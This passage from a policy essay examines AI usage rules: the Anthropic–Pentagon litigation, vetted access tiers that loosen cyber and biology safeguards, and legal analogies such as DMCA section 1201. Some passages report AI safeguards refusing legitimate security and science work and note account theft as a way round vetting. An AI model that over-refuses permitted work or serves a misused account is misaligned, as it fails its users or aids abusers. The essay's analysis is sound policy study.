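On 27 August 2026 the district court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. It found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The statute Hegseth relied on concerns an adversary who might sabotage military systems. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and was relying on its own distrust of the company. Officials had also kept negotiating, and the day after Hegseth signed the designation, an under secretary wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that they were "very close".

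Four weeks later, on 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result. By two votes to one, it upheld a parallel designation that Hegseth had made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which sends challenges directly to that court. The majority found that the Secretary had not exceeded his authority under the act or the Constitution, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority had stressed how unpredictable AI models are (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). That is also true of the models the department buys from Anthropic's competitors.

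Because the rulings concern different statutes, both could stand for now. The department can keep Claude out of the systems covered by the September decision, but it cannot enforce Hegseth's order that its contractors stop all business with Anthropic.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The case was still open in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

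Neither decision settles who should write the prohibitions. The district court accepted that the department could choose any supplier, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch to another. The courts disagreed about how far the government may punish a supplier that refuses. Public law offers little guidance on who should write the prohibitions, and even the EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

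OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Its November policy still bars mass domestic surveillance and requires human judgement over the use of force. It is not obvious how those limits fit with a demand for "all lawful uses".

### Notice, vague terms and late enforcement

With a list of prohibitions, people know in advance what they may not do, and they can do everything else without asking. In February 2021, when OpenAI still approved applications one by one, it clarified that developers could not build tools that wrote tweets or Instagram posts, according to its changelog. That now seems a very mild use of AI, and under a list of prohibited harms, developers could have built such tools without waiting for OpenAI to change its mind.

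A prohibition gives users less notice of what is banned when its wording is vague. Anthropic prohibits creating "deceptive or misleading information about a group, entity, or person", which could cover a generous job reference as well as a smear campaign. The company presumably doesn't enforce the rule against such references, but users can't tell that from the policy. Laws can be vague too. The European Commission needed well over a hundred pages of guidelines to explain the original eight prohibitions in Article 5 of the EU AI Act, including what counts as "significant harm".

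Detailed wording helps, but drafters often learn which details to include only after someone has caused the harm. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that state media, propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and invented news sites. The policy already prohibited this, but in several separate sections. Anthropic responded with a single section on deceptive campaigns, which mentions planting websites to influence the answers of search engines and other AI systems.

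Closing an account may be an adequate response to a fake news site, since other companies can take the site down or stop linking to it. But a user who has obtained a working exploit or a recipe for a nerve agent still has it after losing the account. In fields like cybersecurity and chemistry, companies therefore try to block harmful requests before the model answers, and they refuse some honest users as a result.

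## How do AI companies grant dual-use capabilities for approved work?

Anthropic and OpenAI run trusted access programmes for some of the honest users their safeguards would otherwise block. Applicants prove who they are and describe their work. Everyone without approval keeps the public version.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only vetted users can use Mythos. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that if someone asked the public version for an exploit, the safeguards would pass the request to one of the company's Opus models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the public Opus models also block most security work.

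Anthropic has good reason to be careful with this request. In one of its tests, Mythos wrote an exploit for a publicly known Windows flaw in 31 minutes (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026), and very few companies install security updates that quickly.

The public safeguards have become less restrictive. Anthropic expected them to interrupt users of Claude Code, its programming tool, about 60% less often per session with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5. The safeguards also blocked harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology 85% less often. But part of the expected drop in interruptions comes from a rule change that lets Fable look for software flaws, though not write exploits for them. Neither percentage measures how many legitimate requests Fable still blocks.

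### From pilots to open applications

OpenAI's biology programme is probably the oldest of these schemes. It seems to date from 2025, since its description refers to a safety report OpenAI published that July. In December, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reported that the company's models had improved their scores on hacking challenges from 27% to 76% in three months. Early in 2026 the company began piloting Trusted Access for Cyber. By April it was expanding the pilot to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

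In May OpenAI introduced Daybreak, the wider initiative that now includes the access scheme. It announced the Blue and Red tiers in August, days after delaying its Astra model because tests showed the model had critical hacking abilities, as Axios reported. It now offers defenders $1 billion in Daybreak credits.

Anthropic began with a much smaller group. *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in April that companies including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase would use an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find and repair flaws in critical software. More than 40 other organisations also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits. In June it added about 150 organisations. Separately, the original Cyber Verification Program blocked less of vetted security teams' work on the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic merged the two programs in October.

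Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. Anthropic's scanning of open-source software found another 5,500 by October, and more than 33,000 flaws have so far been rated critical or high severity. These numbers come from a survey of some of the partners and count flaws found, whether or not they were repaired. Still, they suggest that refusing this work to everyone would leave many serious flaws unfound.

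The US government has also affected who gets access. Export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the company restored access for a set of American organisations after the government approved this on 26 June, and the controls ended four days later. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for Glasswing's other partners, including those abroad.

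### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

All three tiers of the current programme include the Mythos models. They differ in how much the safeguards allow.

| Tier | Work it unlocks | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether reported flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
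| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development, building attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None |

No tier allows mass destruction of data or devices, physical damage, election interference, extortion or denial-of-service attacks. The ordinary safeguards on biology also apply to members. Anthropic warns that Claude may still block some work that a member's tier allows.

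An individual applicant needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must give its legal name, address and registration number. Both must describe their security work. For Red Team Access, a small testing firm without an accreditation can instead show that it has existed for a year, advertises testing services, employs two certified testers and has recently worked for a client. A LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

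Much of the application is about whether somebody could steal or misuse the account, because a thief who takes over a tester's account gets the tester's access without having to invent a purpose. Even for Defense Access, an organisation must confirm that its staff log in with more than a password and that it replaces its software access keys every seven days. From 15 December Anthropic will stop allowing these keys in this tier. A Red Team applicant must also confirm that it runs background checks on staff and controls their devices.

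Applicants for Specialized Access must show they have permission to test critical systems and list the activities that Red Team Access does not allow. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each applicant. Glasswing's existing members move into this tier without new approval for current models.

Approval covers a broad kind of work, as a medical licence does, whereas a US export licence covers one transaction. Under the earlier version of the programme, Anthropic told the company Fintable in a letter, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), that it had adjusted the safeguards to allow "the cyber use cases you described". But the change meant that Claude would no longer block activities such as basic penetration testing by default, whatever the target system.

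#### Why Anthropic might refuse

Anthropic gives five reasons why an organisation might not get access:

- Its main business is not defensive security.
- Anthropic cannot confirm who it is or what it does.
- The place where it operates makes it more likely that somebody will divert the capability, or that a government will force the organisation to share it.
- It mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.
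- It has applied for a tier with stricter requirements than it can meet.

An organisation with an honest purpose could fail on any of the last four. The third resembles export controls, which also depend on where an item is going and who might obtain it afterwards. A rejected organisation can apply again after seven days, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

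#### Keeping data and serving customers

Members must normally let Anthropic store their data so that it can look for misuse. For Mythos models, it keeps the data for 30 days by default. This lets the company check how members use the models after approval, when their applications may no longer describe their work accurately. The condition is awkward for penetration testers because their conversations can describe unpatched vulnerabilities in a client's systems.

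Organisations that already have an exemption from data retention for Fable or Mythos can keep that exemption for internal security work. Anthropic is also preparing a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will run automated monitoring on data that stays in the customer's cloud storage.

The separate permission that a security firm needs for client work covers only one service or product at a time, and the conditions depend on how close the customer gets to the model:

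- **Managed service:** the firm's staff use Claude, and the customer receives only finished work that they have reviewed. Anthropic accepts applications.
- **Constrained product:** customers use a defensive product built on Claude, but cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts applications for Defense Access only.
- **Unconstrained product:** customers can, for example, write their own prompts. Anthropic does not allow this yet.

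A customer who could write prompts would have the tester's capability without passing the tester's checks. A firm that serves customers without permission can lose its membership.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

Daybreak Red adds authorised penetration testing and exploit development to the defensive work that Blue allows. Individuals can apply only for Blue. The models that members can use with fewer refusals also differ between Blue and Red, according to OpenAI.

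| Model | Without approval | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

Blue members must therefore choose between an older model with reduced refusals and a newer one with the standard refusals. OpenAI says it is working on extending Astra's reduced refusals to Blue members.

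Approved access must be turned on before it takes effect. In an organisation, an administrator first enables Daybreak for particular staff or projects. The user then turns on a switch in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Developers who connect their own software to OpenAI's models name the tier in each request. With earlier models, a request that named no tier got the highest one available to that project. Starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, such a request gets standard safeguards. This is the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended for computer systems in 1975. It prevents a member's unrelated work from accidentally running with weaker safeguards, but a dishonest member can still select them deliberately.

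OpenAI protects individual accounts more strictly than Anthropic does. Individuals need a hardware security key, a small physical device used to verify logins, as well as a paid plan and an identity check. A passkey stored in software does not qualify. Existing individual members had until 1 October to comply. Someone who steals a password can't log in without the key, but the key's owner can still lend it to somebody.

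OpenAI does not list reasons for refusal, but says it considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last factor could favour a large security company over an unknown researcher with equally honest intentions. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says these measures will not prevent all misuse, which is why the company keeps other safeguards.

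Approved Daybreak members are still subject to data retention. They also may not resell Daybreak or build it into products for customers, though such bans have not stopped people from reselling access to AI models in general. Firms that want to serve customers have a separate partner programme, whose members include Accenture, IBM, KPMG and PwC.

In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced the newest model as one trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. If a tester tells the model to attack one server, it should leave the supplier's adjacent server alone. This control helps an honest tester avoid accidents, but it doesn't establish that the tester had permission to attack the first server.

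### What members promise OpenAI

The contract that organisations accept both limits use to permitted purposes and prohibits harmful uses. Its terms appear in English in OpenAI's *Prašyti patikimos prieigos kibernetiniam saugumui*, a Lithuanian version of the application form from August 2026.

Members may use OpenAI's programme only for "Approved Use Cases", which the contract defines as "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes". These include security testing, vulnerability research and preparing defences, but exclude any use that "may cause harm, disruption, or unauthorized access". OpenAI presumably doesn't mean to rule out penetration testing, since it approves security testing. But read literally, the exclusion would cover many penetration tests, because even a careful one may crash a server.

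The same contract bans "Cyber Abuse". The August version lists techniques, including exploitation, social engineering, evading detection and moving between computers inside a network. Hired testers do all of these, so an exception protects authorised testing, research and education, as long as the activity does not enable real harm, target live systems without authorisation or give practical help to abusers.

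OpenAI's current help page defines Cyber Abuse more sensibly, as compromising the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system. This includes dual-use work done with malicious intent, without authorisation or beyond what was authorised. Under this definition, a tester's methods matter much less than the system owner's permission.

Members have to satisfy both lists. Suppose an approved company's staff want to write an exploit for a hacking competition. The exception for education probably exempts this from the Cyber Abuse ban, but a competition is not obviously a defensive purpose. Unless it counts as training for defence, the contract does not allow it, even though no harm is likely. The ban matters more for people outside the programme, because it applies to all of OpenAI's services.

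The contract also makes the stated purpose legally binding. A member that puts false or misleading information on the form, or fails to report a change, commits a "material breach", which is serious enough to justify strong remedies such as ending the contract. The company guarantees that the answers are correct "in all respects", so an honest mistake could count as a breach, even though the person who signs confirms them only to the best of their knowledge after reasonable checks.

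This means OpenAI doesn't have to prove criminal intent, as a prosecutor would under the Convention on Cybercrime. If a firm says it tests its own network and then attacks a competitor's, OpenAI can end the firm's access because the description was false, but it first has to discover this.

A member must also tell OpenAI immediately if it suspects that somebody has used its access for an unapproved purpose. The member is responsible for everything done with its credentials. If a use that breaks the terms leads a third party to make a claim against OpenAI, the member must cover the cost, without the usual limit on its liability. Government bodies are excused if the law forbids them from agreeing to this. A testing firm with assets and a reputation will take that liability seriously, but a thief using a shell company will not. Henderson and Lemley's doubts about enforcing terms of use matter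 less here, because OpenAI knows who signed and can cut off access without going to court.

Government users accept narrower terms, which allow only defensive work for an approved mission, government system or protected infrastructure and prohibit offensive operations. A contractor can use this access for the government's work but not to protect its own offices.

### What happens to the request for an exploit

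The hired penetration tester from the opening section gets different answers depending on the programme and tier. If the tester has no approval, both companies' safeguards will probably block the request.

Anthropic's Defense Access includes validating vulnerabilities but not developing exploits. That boundary is unclear because the most convincing way to show that a flaw is real is often to exploit it. Daybreak Blue has a similar problem. The Blue version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed very few of OpenAI's advanced security requests. Yet OpenAI reports that it performed best in the standard version of a benchmark that asks a model to turn a flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, into a full exploit. The model clearly has the skill, and Blue apparently allows some exploit work, at least in a benchmark.

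With Red Team Access, a tester can get the exploit if the target belongs to their own organisation. A firm working for a client also needs approval as a managed service. If both reviews finish on schedule, the firm waits about three weeks in total. The client receives only work that the firm's staff have reviewed.

Daybreak Red allows exploit development once the user has switched it on. The rules for client work are less clear. OpenAI lets members test systems they do not own if they have explicit authorisation, as a hired tester would. But it also limits Daybreak to internal use and says members may not use it for their customers. The sensible reading is that the tester may run the test but may not give the client access to the model, though a cautious firm would ask OpenAI before relying on that.

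The safeguards for public users apply to a thief without approval. It is harder to stop a thief who works for an approved testing firm, because the request looks like any colleague's. The AI company then depends on monitoring, or on the firm noticing and reporting the misuse.

### Access for biology

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved researchers a version of Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research and development. The model's safeguards in other fields stay in place. A researcher without approval who asks Fable for help with life-sciences development gets an answer from an Opus model instead.

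That restriction can hinder legitimate science. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that attach to targets in the body, an early step in developing many drugs. Outside laboratories tested its designs for 12 targets and found that nearly half worked, compared with a typical rate of 10–15%.

Anthropic developed the programme and enrolled its first participants in partnership with the US government. At launch, Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations. The programme was still invite-only in September 2026, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs. By November Anthropic was inviting life-sciences researchers to apply.

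OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a programme for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI says it considers the intended use and the institution's biosafety and security controls. Approved users get more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but the models still block anything associated with making weapons. OpenAI mentions no government role in choosing members. Institutions request an application through their account representative, so a small laboratory without a contract has no obvious way to apply.

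Biosafety controls give OpenAI a kind of evidence that it rarely has in cybersecurity. Growing a pathogen requires equipment and a place to work, while security testing requires little more than a laptop. An institution with a well-run laboratory is more likely to notice if a member of staff uses its equipment or space in a strange way. Biosafety controls are less useful as evidence about researchers who work entirely on computers.

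### Removing the capability instead

A developer can avoid vetting users by making the model worse at dangerous work for everyone. This is difficult in cybersecurity, because removing texts about hacking from the training data may not remove the skill. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's cybersecurity abilities to its general strength in programming and reasoning, and weakening those would make the model worse for all users.

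Removing knowledge from a model also denies it to both testers and thieves, and neither can apply to have it restored. Access tiers can give testers that knowledge while withholding it from thieves, at least when the company's checks work.

But tiers work only while the developer controls access to the model. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can run a copy on their own computers without the developer's classifiers or staff monitoring its use. Changing what the model learns is one of the few safeguards that remain in a downloaded copy, and a skilled user may be able to undo even that with further training.

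## What happens to uses that nobody foresaw?

A trusted access programme can approve only the kinds of work its drafters thought to describe. New uses keep appearing after the rules are written, and the default rule applies to them. Suppose a company releases an AI model that can imitate anyone's voice from a short recording, with a policy that mentions only film dubbing and audiobooks. People about to lose their speech to motor neurone disease want to use it to preserve their voices, and fraudsters want to use it to imitate a bank's customers on the phone. If the company can't tell these requests apart, it has to allow both or refuse both.

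### When it pays to allow an unlisted use

Let p be the share of people seeking the use who would each do harm H, and suppose everyone else would gain B. Allowing the use brings an average gain of (1 − p) × B per person and an average harm of p × H. The gain is larger when

p < B / (B + H)

If each honest user gains 1 unit (B) and each fraudster does 10 units of harm (H), the threshold is 1/11, so the company should allow the use if fewer than about 9% of users are fraudsters. With 5 fraudsters among 100 users, the gain is 95 units and the harm is 50, so the company should allow the use. With 20 fraudsters, the gain is 80 and the harm is 200, so it should not.

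Now suppose the unlisted use is advice on altering a virus, and H is 10,000. The threshold falls to about 0.01%. Almost no company knows its users well enough to be confident that fewer than one in 10,000 is dangerous, so companies should refuse to give this advice.

However, a refusal prevents harm only if the user can't get equally good help elsewhere. If 90% of the harmful users have an equal substitute, such as a competitor's model, refusals prevent only a tenth of the harm. The company should then replace H with H/10 in the formula.

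| Harm from one misuse (B = 1) | Threshold if harmful users have no substitute | Threshold if 90% of them have one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% |

Substitutes therefore matter a lot for moderate harms, but a company would still need to be very sure of its users before allowing the virus advice. If five companies each allow a use because the other four do, each may be reasoning correctly, yet the harm still happens. A legislature can remove the substitutes by binding all five, so it can sometimes justify a stricter default than a single company could.

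The formula leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- **Honest users' substitutes.** If 90% of the honest users can also go elsewhere, refusing them costs a tenth as much, and the threshold for H = 10 returns to 9%.
- **Uncertainty about H.** If there is a 99% chance that H is 10 and a 1% chance that it is 10,000, the average is about 110. The threshold is then 0.9%, a tenth of what it would be if the company ignored the unlikely case.
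- **Deterrence.** The threat of prison may discourage some fraudsters from asking at all, which lowers p. It does less to discourage people who expect to stay anonymous.
- **The cost of writing lists.** Somebody has to research each entry. If a capability has few legitimate uses and many harmful ones, listing the legitimate ones is cheaper.

Anderljung and Hazell reach a compatible view without the formula. They would restrict a capability when the possible harm is high, other measures are insufficient and the restriction can be targeted. They also warn that developers can't foresee every misuse of a large model by testing it before release. As a result, p and H are usually guesses when somebody has to choose the default.

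### Deciding in advance or afterwards

Drafters can also postpone part of the decision, a choice Louis Kaplow analysed in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, as with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. With a standard, such as a ban on driving at excessive speed, a court decides much of this afterwards.

A rule takes more work to write than a standard, because somebody has to investigate the question in advance, but a standard takes more work to apply, because people have to guess what it means and courts have to decide each case. Kaplow therefore argued that rules suit behaviour that is common and similar from case to case, since the same research can be used many times, and that standards suit rare and varied behaviour, since much of the work of writing detailed rules would go into cases that never come up.

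A list of permitted purposes or of prohibited harms can include standards that let somebody approve an unforeseen use without waiting for a new law. The GDPR's compatibility test is one such standard, and off-label prescribing similarly leaves new uses of a drug to a doctor's judgement.

New uses of AI often don't stay rare, though. A use that nobody had thought of in January could account for millions of requests by June, so a company might begin with a standard and write a rule once it has seen enough cases. An AI model can also apply a standard to a request within seconds, which removes much of the cost that worried Kaplow. Users would still find the result hard to predict. And a standard that a court applies only after the harm is done would do little to prevent a misuse that could start an epidemic.

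### When a legal term stops serving its purpose

Lawmakers often can't write their real aim into a rule, so they use a proxy, something related to the aim that is easier to check. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, by the legal research institute LawAI, describes how proxies fail, either because the drafters chose badly or because the technology changed.

Congress passed a law on home taping in 1992, when it expected digital tape recorders to become standard household equipment. The law added royalties to the price of digital recording devices, but its definition of a digital musical recording left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. A few years later a federal appeals court held that the Rio, an early MP3 player, was exempt because it copied music from a hard drive. The judges recognised that this exemption would "effectively eviscerate" the law.

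Nevada had the opposite problem in 2011 with the first American law on driverless cars. The law defined them so loosely that its strict requirements also covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to repeal it and write another.

Even a good proxy can become obsolete. In 1991 the United States restricted exports of computers that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. As ordinary computers improved, the government raised the limit to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and 12,300 million in 1999. It raised the limit three more times in 2000, ending at 85,000 million. By then, buyers could link cheap unrestricted machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, but the government kept using the measure until 2006.

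LawAI expects the same problem with rules based on the computing power used to train a model, such as the one still in the EU's AI Act. As chips get cheaper and training methods improve, a fixed threshold will cover models that are no longer unusual and miss capable models trained with less computing power.

When a term becomes too narrow, a prohibition misses new harms and a list of permitted purposes excludes new legitimate uses. LawAI recommends stating a rule's purpose in its text, so that courts can interpret the rule in light of that purpose, and avoiding proxies where the rule would work without them. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further than most laws by making its definition of a weapon depend directly on purpose.

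### American law on digital locks

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), passed in 1998, generally makes it illegal to break a digital lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. Software is copyrighted, so the ban affects people who want to examine the software in a car or an insulin pump as well as people who copy films.

Congress included a few permanent exemptions and a procedure for adding temporary ones. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, can exempt further uses for the next three years. Petitioners must show that the ban is more likely than not to hamper lawful uses during that time (Federal Register, 2024). This is a permitted-purpose regime because an unlisted use remains illegal until it is exempted.

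The same section also bans distributing tools made for breaking locks. According to LawAI, the drafters were thinking of "black boxes", physical devices like the ones that let people watch cable channels without paying. Pirates turned out to use free software instead, and courts applied the ban to people who posted such programs or even linked to them. The temporary exemptions don't lift the ban on tools, so somebody with permission to break a lock may have to work out how to do it without help.

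#### How security research got its exemption

The DMCA's permanent exemption for security testing requires permission from the computer's owner or operator, and it has other conditions that researchers found hard to rely on. In 2005 J. Alex Halderman, a graduate student at Princeton, found security flaws in the copy protection software that Sony BMG's music CDs installed on customers' computers. He delayed publishing for several weeks while he took legal advice about the DMCA.

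Halderman and his professor, Edward Felten, petitioned for an exemption, and in 2006 the Librarian allowed security research on CDs of this kind. Researchers who wanted to examine cars, medical devices and voting machines had to make their own case, and won a broader exemption in 2015, seventeen years after Congress passed the ban. For most devices, the exemption didn't take effect until a year later. The Librarian removed the list of device types in 2018 and the condition that the research must not break any other law in 2021.

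#### The request for AI research

In the next round, researchers asked for an exemption to study the "trustworthiness" of generative AI, meaning whether systems produce biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing output. They said section 1201 discouraged this work because the section protects safeguards on online platforms, including the systems that check users' accounts. Opponents replied that the exemption was too broad and might even cover Blu-ray players, that the researchers hadn't explained which locks they needed to break, and that it was too early to make law on such a new technology.

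NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that the Copyright Office must consult, supported an exemption. It thought section 1201 didn't apply to most of the research, but that some prompts might count as breaking a digital lock. It also believed academics who said the law had a "chilling effect" on their work.

The Librarian refused the request in October 2024, on the Register's recommendation. The Register accepted that the research was important, but found that the obstacles came from companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption would not change. Suzy Wilson, a Copyright Office official, said the refusal was not a judgement on the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

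The Register was right that an exemption from copyright law wouldn't stop a company from closing a researcher's account. But NTIA's argument about uncertainty seems stronger than the Register acknowledged. If section 1201 doesn't apply to most of this research, an exemption would have done copyright owners very little harm and would have reassured the researchers.

#### The round now under way

Petitions for the next exemptions were due on 24 August 2026. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) explains that on 28 October the Register announced she intended to recommend renewing all but one of the existing exemptions. The exemption for security research is among those she would renew. The Office also received 25 petitions for new or expanded exemptions, compared with 11 in the previous round. The first comments on them are due on 7 December,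 and successful petitioners will get their exemptions in October 2027.

This timetable can delay new uses for years. Somebody who needed an exemption in November 2024, just after the last round ended, would have to wait almost three years. Somebody who invents a use in December 2026 has missed the deadline and probably can't get a separate exemption before October 2030.

A broadly worded exemption can avoid some of this delay. Academic researchers already had permission to break digital locks to analyse large collections of books and films by computer. Gayed (2026), in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, reports that when publishers raised concerns about AI, the Copyright Office answered that this exemption also covers compiling datasets to train AI models. The researchers therefore didn't need a new petition, though the exemption applies only to those at nonprofit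 institutions and has other limits.

The Register would not automatically renew the exemption that lets hospitals and independent technicians repair medical devices. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Fair Use Repairs On Med Device Software* reports that on 1 September a federal appeals court rejected two industry groups' challenge to the exemption, finding that such repairs were fair use of the software. Eight weeks later the Copyright Office reopened the question, after AdvaMed, a trade association for device makers, submitted sworn statements that servicing software is a separate work from the software that runs the device and has separate locks. The repairers now have to argue their case again.

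#### How well the default fits

Section 1201 refuses by default whether p is high or low. Many people who break the lock on a film probably want an illegal copy, so refusing by default may be reasonable there, though free decryption programs make it less effective. Hardly anyone breaks the lock on a tractor to pirate its software. For tractors, medical devices and voting machines, the formula favours allowing the use unless the change itself could be dangerous, and safety law can deal with that danger separately.

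The exemptions granted every three years lift the ban for one class at a time, after somebody has collected the evidence. It's hard to say how much research the ban prevented, because most of the evidence is researchers' own testimony, and people who gave up early left little record.

### British law on new recreational drugs

Britain took the opposite approach to recreational drugs until 2016. The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 listed dangerous drugs, and selling any other drug was legal unless another law, such as the one on medicines, prohibited it. Chemists could avoid the list by slightly changing a molecule. The government banned mephedrone, a stimulant, in April 2010, and in July it banned naphyrone, which dealers had started to sell as a replacement. In 2014 alone, the EU's drug monitoring agency counted 101 drugs it had not seen before.

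The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 reversed the default. Since 26 May 2016 it has been illegal to produce or supply any substance for human consumption that can have a psychoactive effect, unless it is exempt. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Have legislative changes curbed use of ‘legal highs’?* notes that the ban applies regardless of a substance's potential for harm. Medicines, alcohol, tobacco, caffeine and ordinary food are among the exemptions. Drugs on the 1971 list stay under the older law. Possession for personal use is legal, except in prison.

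#### What the official review found

The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) is the main official evidence on the results. The researchers could only compare the country before and after the ban, because it applied everywhere at once. The set of substances the Act covered also kept changing, as ministers moved some of them to the 1971 list.

The clearest effect was on shops. Police identified 332 retailers that had closed or stopped selling the drugs, and most British websites that sold them had stopped before the Act took effect. Prices seem to have risen. Among people aged 16 to 24, the share who told the Crime Survey for England and Wales that they had used such a drug in the past year fell from 2.6% in 2015–16 to 1.2% in 2016–17. The Home Office found no sign that the decline was due to a general fall in drug use or to people becoming less willing to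 admit it.

Use changed much less in other groups. It did not change significantly among children under 16, and in prisons it stayed widespread and sometimes increased. Street dealers replaced shops as the main source, especially of synthetic cannabinoids, which imitate cannabis and can be far stronger. Some recreational users still bought from shops and websites, and sales on the dark web continued.

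Chemists also kept producing new substances. The Home Office suggested they still had a reason to avoid both the 1971 Act, which has heavier penalties, and other countries' drug laws. A default ban in one country does little to discourage a manufacturer who sells worldwide.

The Home Office concluded that the Act had achieved most of its main aims. In *Psychoactive substances act* (2018), the drug reform group Transform read the same evidence as an admission of failure, because the trade had moved to street dealers and the "cat and mouse" game had continued. Both readings are partly right. The ban worked on customers who bought from a shop because it was easy and legal, and on shopkeepers with a business to lose. Homeless users and prisoners could get the same drugs elsewhere, as in the right-hand column of the table above.

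#### Deaths since the ban

By the time of the review, deaths linked to these drugs had fallen in England and Wales but risen sharply in Scotland, largely because of etizolam, a sedative that dealers sold as fake Valium. The fall in England and Wales did not last. The Office for National Statistics recorded 61 deaths involving new psychoactive substances in 2017, 125 in 2018 and 258 in 2021.

These figures don't isolate the Act's effect, because they include drugs that ministers had since moved to the 1971 list and count deaths by year of registration, often months after the person died. But they make it hard to claim that the default ban produced a lasting fall in deaths.

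Ministers have also kept adding drugs to the 1971 list. The 2016 Act already covered new nitazenes, a group of very strong synthetic opioids, but it allows at most seven years in prison for supplying them. In 2024 ministers put more than a dozen of them in Class A, where the maximum sentence is life, and in January 2025 they added a general definition to cover variants. Deaths involving nitazenes in England and Wales nevertheless rose from 52 in 2023 to 195 in 2024. In Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Home Office*, ministers say they have no plans to change either law substantially.

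#### The effect on honest uses

A default ban on psychoactive substances could have stopped a good deal of neuroscience research. Scientists raised this concern while Parliament was debating the bill, and the final Act exempts research that an ethics committee has approved. By 2018 the Home Office knew of no evidence that the Act had harmed exempt activities or trade in exempt substances, and ministers had not needed to amend the exemptions.

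Researchers have complained much more about the 1971 Act. A scientist who wants to study psilocybin, the active ingredient in magic mushrooms, needs a Home Office licence because the drug is in the strictest category for research. The list of prohibited drugs has hindered research more than the ban on everything unlisted because of how each law treats scientists.

The Act's exempt list has needed so little updating partly because psychoactive substances have only a few widely accepted uses, and Parliament knew most of them. Drafters of a similar list for software or an AI model would have to anticipate far more legitimate uses.

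### Ways to update a list

Any list needs a way to account for new uses. The same method can affect a list of permitted purposes very differently from a list of prohibited harms.

| Method | Effect on a list of permitted purposes | Effect on a list of prohibited harms |
|---|---|---|
| Petition | Somebody with a new honest use asks to add it, and waits | Somebody who has seen a new harm asks for a ban, while the harm continues |
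| Expiry date | The use becomes forbidden again unless somebody renews the permission | The use becomes legal again unless somebody renews the ban |
| Supervised trial | A few people try an unlisted use under observation | A few people try a banned use under observation |
| Emergency ban | An authority suspends a permission | An authority adds a harm before it has full evidence |

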